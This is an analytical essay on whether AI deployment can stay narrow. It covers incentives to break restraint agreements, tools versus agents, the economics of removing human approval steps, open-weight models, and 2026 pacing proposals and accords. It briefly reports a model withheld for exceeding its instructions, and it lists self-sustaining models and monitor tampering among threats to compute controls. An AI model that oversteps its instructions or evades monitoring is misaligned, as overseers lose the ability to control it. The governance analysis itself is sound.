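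Secrecy delays rivals' response. An AI company could quietly sell the forbidden agents to a few customers or use them in its own business, and rivals might notice only when the company's costs fell. An agreement that everyone has kept can also collapse if one company mistakes a rival's ordinary success for cheating.

A lasting lead does the most damage to the agreement. If the first company to break the agreement still earns 12 after its rivals respond, more than the 10 it earned before, it would break the agreement however patient it is.

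A law can keep companies restrained by changing b. If a regulator took away the extra 15 a company earned each period by breaking the rule, even a very impatient company would have nothing to gain. If the regulator caught only half of the violations, it would have to fine companies 30 for each one it caught. Companies may also need government involvement because an agreement between competitors to limit what they sell could break competition law.

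The game leaves out motives other than profit. Managers who think selling such agents could cause a disaster might refuse to sell them even if every rival did. But their restraint wouldn't keep AI use narrow unless the rivals shared their fear.

### Tools and agents

Narrow use might also be stable if customers simply prefer specialised tools. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, expects AI to develop as a large collection of services, such as translating a text or designing a spacecraft, rather than as a single general agent that pursues open-ended goals and improves itself. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

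Drexler argues that such an agent would offer buyers little that a collection of services could not. People value AI for what it does, and no single job requires every ability. Developers can test separate components, compare competing versions and reuse the ones that work. Making a system better at a bounded task also tends to remove computation that doesn't help with it, so competition would favour focused systems.

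This does not imply narrow use, because Drexler's services would together cover every task, including developing new services. Drexler also thinks people will probably build general agents anyway, because so many want to, unless someone prevents it.

Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that even a world of tools would be unstable. In the essay, a tool gives people information to act on, while an agent acts by itself. Customers want the result more than the advice. For example, they would rather be driven to their destination than be given excellent directions.

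Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to run next. It can also behave like a tool by only answering questions, so it should never do worse than one. That conclusion assumes the agent has learned when not to act. OpenAI withheld a model in September 2026 because the model exceeded its instructions, which suggests that developers can't take this for granted.

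The economic part of the essay relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process gains when one part of it gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

Here p is the share of the total time that the improved part originally took, and s is how many times faster it now runs. If a person accounts for half the delay in a firm's trading decisions, even an infinitely fast machine can only make them twice as fast.

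Amdahl's law also implies that removing the person becomes more valuable as the machine improves. Suppose a machine prepares a decision and a person then takes ten minutes to approve it.

| Machine's time | Total time with approval | Speed-up from removing approval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes | 60 minutes | 1.2 times |
| 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 3 times |
| 30 seconds | 10.5 minutes | 21 times |

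A firm might not bother to remove the approval step in the first case, but it would be under great pressure to do so in the last if its customers cared about speed. (If they didn't, it could hire more people to approve decisions in parallel.)

Gwern gives chess as an example of how the human role can shrink. In contests where people teamed up with computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, players mostly picked between moves that the computer suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings. People can also get worse at checking a computer's work when they stop doing it regularly, as when drivers follow satellite navigation without looking at road signs.

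But chess has clear rules and a quick result, and a lost game harms nobody. In business, it can be worth waiting for someone who is accountable. Suppose a company loses $20 to delay each time a clerk has to approve a payment. Its AI agent makes one $100,000 mistake in every 1,000 payments, and the clerk catches half of them. Approval then saves an average of $50 per payment, more than the delay costs. If a better agent makes only one such mistake in 10,000 payments, approval saves an average of $5 per payment, and the company would save money by dropping the approval step.

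Accountability therefore keeps a person in the process only while mistakes are common or very expensive, or where the law requires a responsible person. In 2012, faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour. Gwern notes that high-speed traders can't stay profitable with many people in their decision loops, which makes such failures hard to stop. Competition can lead firms to leave people out even when mistakes can be this expensive.

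Drexler distinguishes between tactical and strategic decisions. Competition favours handing AI the tactical ones, which must be made fast, such as guiding a missile or making a trade. Strategic decisions leave more time, and a system that can make an excellent choice can also offer a leader several excellent options. Speed and control can also be compatible. American nuclear strategy, for instance, took decades to plan but allows a response within minutes. For these reasons, Drexler expects senior decision makers to keep their authority.

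That may well be right about chief executives and generals, but it does little to keep AI use narrow. Most paid work is carrying out somebody else's decisions. A company could keep every strategic choice with its board while AI agents did nearly all its accounting, purchasing and customer service.

Developers have so far moved towards agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns of human extinction from AI, says AI companies build agents because it makes business sense and users want them. The heavy use of coding agents supports this. But as Drexler expected, the agents mostly work on bounded tasks that people give them. A single general model can supply thousands of such services, so customers do not have to choose between specialised help and general ability. A preference for specialised help would therefore not stop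 AI from spreading.

### Suppliers outside the agreement

Open-weight models make it harder for AI companies to keep use narrow by refusing to sell. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models overall. If so, a refusal would delay a determined customer by about four months, provided the customer had the hardware and the open-weight model could do the job. The gap on individual tasks can be much larger than average scores suggest. Even a free model would be of little help to a firm held back by the cost of reorganising or of checking the model's work.

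The lag would probably also change if the leading companies slowed down, because those behind learn from them. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind American ones but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely. Through what ChinaTalk calls "drafting", Chinese companies can train on the answers of American models, copy methods that have already worked and buy similar training data more cheaply.

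ChinaTalk considers two ways in which the United States might slow down:

- If American companies held each new model back for another six months, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it. The gap might therefore stay about the same or even widen.
- If the United States limited computing power or the use of AI in AI research, it would lose part of its lead but probably not all of it.

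A limit might set companies back less than people expect. If each year's progress takes four times as much computing power as the year before, a company that gave up half of its computing power would be only about six months behind where it would otherwise have been. China is also short of chips, so its companies could not easily use the delay to pull ahead.

This is a reason to think that one country could restrain its developers for a while without an international agreement. But ChinaTalk's estimates are about who has the best model, and a country can gain more from using a slightly older model widely than from limiting a newer one to a few tasks. Chinese firms could therefore get further ahead in use even if the United States restrained its developers.

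### A lead that lasts

The longer a lead lasts, the more a country or company risks by holding back. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, models when an early lead in artificial general intelligence would grow by itself and when rivals would catch up. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that keeps growing by itself until the follower can no longer catch up within a useful time, barring a large outside shock.

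The model compares two groups of countries. Income per person depends on capital per person, the quality of technology and how widely people deploy AI. The gap between leader and follower is:

income gap = α × capital gap + (1 − α) × (technology gap + deployment gap)

Each gap is a difference in logarithms, and α is the share of income that goes to capital. The formula has a separate term for deployment, so we can use it to compare wide and narrow use of the same technology.

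A group that chose narrow use would fall far behind even if its AI were as good as the leading group's. Suppose α is 0.4 and both groups have equal capital. For every human worker, AI does the work of two extra workers in the leading group but only a fifth of a worker in the other. The leading group then has 2.5 times as much effective labour per person and about 1.7 times as much income. If investors move capital until it earns the same return in both groups, the leading group's income rises to 2.5 times the other's.

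Whether the gap keeps growing depends on how strongly wider use feeds back into better AI and more chips by bringing in data and money. The spread of knowledge to the follower and the time it takes to build new capacity both work against this feedback. As an illustration, if the spread of knowledge removes 20 percent of a lead each year and feedback adds 10 percent, a 10 percent lead shrinks to about 3.5 percent in ten years. If feedback adds 30 percent, the lead grows to about 26 percent over the same period.

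Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions. The leader gained a decisive advantage in some but not in others. Rapidly self-improving AI was enough to produce that advantage, but use and investment could also produce it without AI improving itself. The follower's efforts to narrow the gap worked less well once it had grown, especially against a lead that came from self-improving AI.

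The simulations show what is possible under the model's assumptions but do not estimate how likely it is. The main version assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly, which removes the bottleneck tasks that limit the gains from narrow use. Sytsma also analyses a version with imperfect replacement and finds that a decisive advantage is still possible. Both versions assume that people can deploy the AI reliably, so the model leaves out some of the main reasons for restraint.

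Even so, governments may act on the fear of a lasting lead without knowing whether the fear is justified. Likewise, a company in the repeated game that expected to earn 12 after breaking the agreement would break it even if it actually went on to earn only 6.

### Could governments still impose restraint later?

Governments might respond to these pressures by making restraint compulsory. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers what could take away their ability to do so. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the development of more advanced AI. The paper describes a system of control in which:

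1. Countries ban training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power.
2. They bring all but small groups of AI chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor, and track new chips from the factory.
3. They restrict research that would make the ban easier to evade.
4. They let other countries verify that they are complying.

This system would limit the development of AI without making its use narrow, because people could keep using existing models. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so a government that wanted to limit how people used finished models would have to watch far more machines than one that limited only training.

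Better methods also weaken limits on training. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today and inspectors can't find clusters of 100 chips or fewer, a model of the same ability could be trained undetected after about six years at the slower rate and after less than two years at the faster one. The proposed system therefore also restricts research.

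Barnett groups the developments that could defeat such controls by how hard they would be to reverse. The table lists the main ones.

| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new and much more efficient kinds of AI; the training or release of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of models that can survive without human help |
| Difficult | Losing track of chips or chip production; training methods that work across many small sites; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; changes in the balance of power between countries |
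| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitors; political influence of AI companies; refusal to allow inspections; weak enforcement |

A dangerous model would be hard to delete completely because it is easy to copy. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Training also creates many copies on different machines, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that all of them have been deleted.

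Dependence on AI connects these developments to narrow use. While only a few tasks rely on AI, a government can restrict it at little cost to voters. Once hospitals, banks and households depend on it, restrictions become much more expensive politically. Wider use would therefore tend to protect itself, and a government that wanted to keep AI use narrow would find it easier to start early. (Barnett is concerned mainly with support for further development, and suggests that leaving existing models in use would reduce the opposition.)

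Barnett recommends steps that would keep restraint possible without imposing it yet, such as tracking chips, keeping their production concentrated and sharing information between the United States and China. Small buyers could also rent computing power in large data centres instead of owning chips, which would make AI use easier to monitor but would not limit it to narrow tasks.

Barnett does not estimate when it will be too late to act and says that nobody can currently identify a clear point of no return. The argument for acting early therefore depends on how one weighs a modest sacrifice now against an uncertain risk later. The United States and the Soviet Union set some precedent for intrusive inspection between rivals by allowing it under their nuclear arms treaties, but missiles are much easier to count than copies of a file.

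### Attempts to make restraint hold

Proposals for restraint differ in what they would limit. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that people should not build systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability. A program that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, and the Go-playing system AlphaGo is very capable but narrow. He says systems with two of the three features would need careful management.

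Aguirre expects the permitted tools to bring almost everything people want from AI, including faster medical research. He also thinks they could displace a great many workers over several years. His plan would therefore limit what AI can become but still allow wide use. Governments would enforce it partly through caps on computing power and security features built into chips. The caps would face the problem Barnett describes, because better algorithms would let developers do more under the same cap. Developers would also have a strong incentive to build systems the plan forbids if Gwern is right that customers prefer systems that act on their own.

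In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The statement says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which is almost exactly the problem in the repeated game. It does not set a limit or specify who would enforce one.

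Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more specific proposal on 12 September in the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Evaluators could make restraint more stable if they were free to report breaches, because rivals could then find out sooner.

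To measure progress, Pachocki proposed in November that companies use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. They would agree not to pass a set level until they could monitor their models well enough. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) reports that he named no first limit and that companies had made no binding deal. He also conceded that perplexity doesn't directly track performance on the tasks people care about. A company could make a model more capable without changing the model's perplexity score by letting it reason for longer. Rivals would also need a way to check one another's figures.

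On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company was moving more than a hundred employees to safety and related work. Smaller research projects continued and would make up for some of the delay. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence.

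The postponement shows that a company may hold back alone, at least briefly. Six weeks is about a third of the four months by which open-weight models trail the best ones, and Anthropic could make up some of the time later in development. After its stock market listing, it could also withstand a delay better than a struggling competitor.

Amodei does not expect voluntary steps to be enough and wants a federal law. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. According to UA.News, a regulator could block the release of a model that was too dangerous under the proposal. A law would bind companies that had not volunteered, which would make restraint more stable and help Anthropic commercially.

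The US government has so far chosen a voluntary agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on 29 September covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

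Officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They also committed to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for an independent board committee to review their compliance by the same date. In December, it was therefore too early to tell whether the companies would comply.

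| Proposal or agreement | What it limits | Who enforces it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's essay | The combination of generality, autonomy and high capability | Governments | A proposal |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Pace, once the necessary tools exist | Not specified | A request to the US government |
| Amodei's essays | Pace, especially of AI-run research | Companies at first, then a regulator | One training run postponed and a law proposed |
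| Pachocki's proposal | General capability, measured by perplexity | Companies, probably with outside auditors | No agreed limit |
| White House accord | No limit on pace, generality or range of uses | Company boards and auditors | First deadline on 31 December |

None of these measures would stop a firm from using an existing model for more tasks. Slowing the release of new models could even lead to wider use of the old ones. Some firms may be putting off a redesign because they expect a better model in six months, and slower releases would give them less reason to wait. Their employees and suppliers would also have more time to learn what current models can do.

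Rules that directly limit use are most likely to last where customers can't easily go elsewhere. If a country requires a doctor to approve every prescription, no clinic loses patients to a local rival that leaves the doctor out. A software company under a similar rule would have to compete with foreign companies that let agents work alone. National rules could therefore keep AI use narrow in clinics, courts and schools for much longer than in software or finance, without any agreement between countries. The rules would still depend on voters, who might change their minds if people abroad were getting better care for less money.
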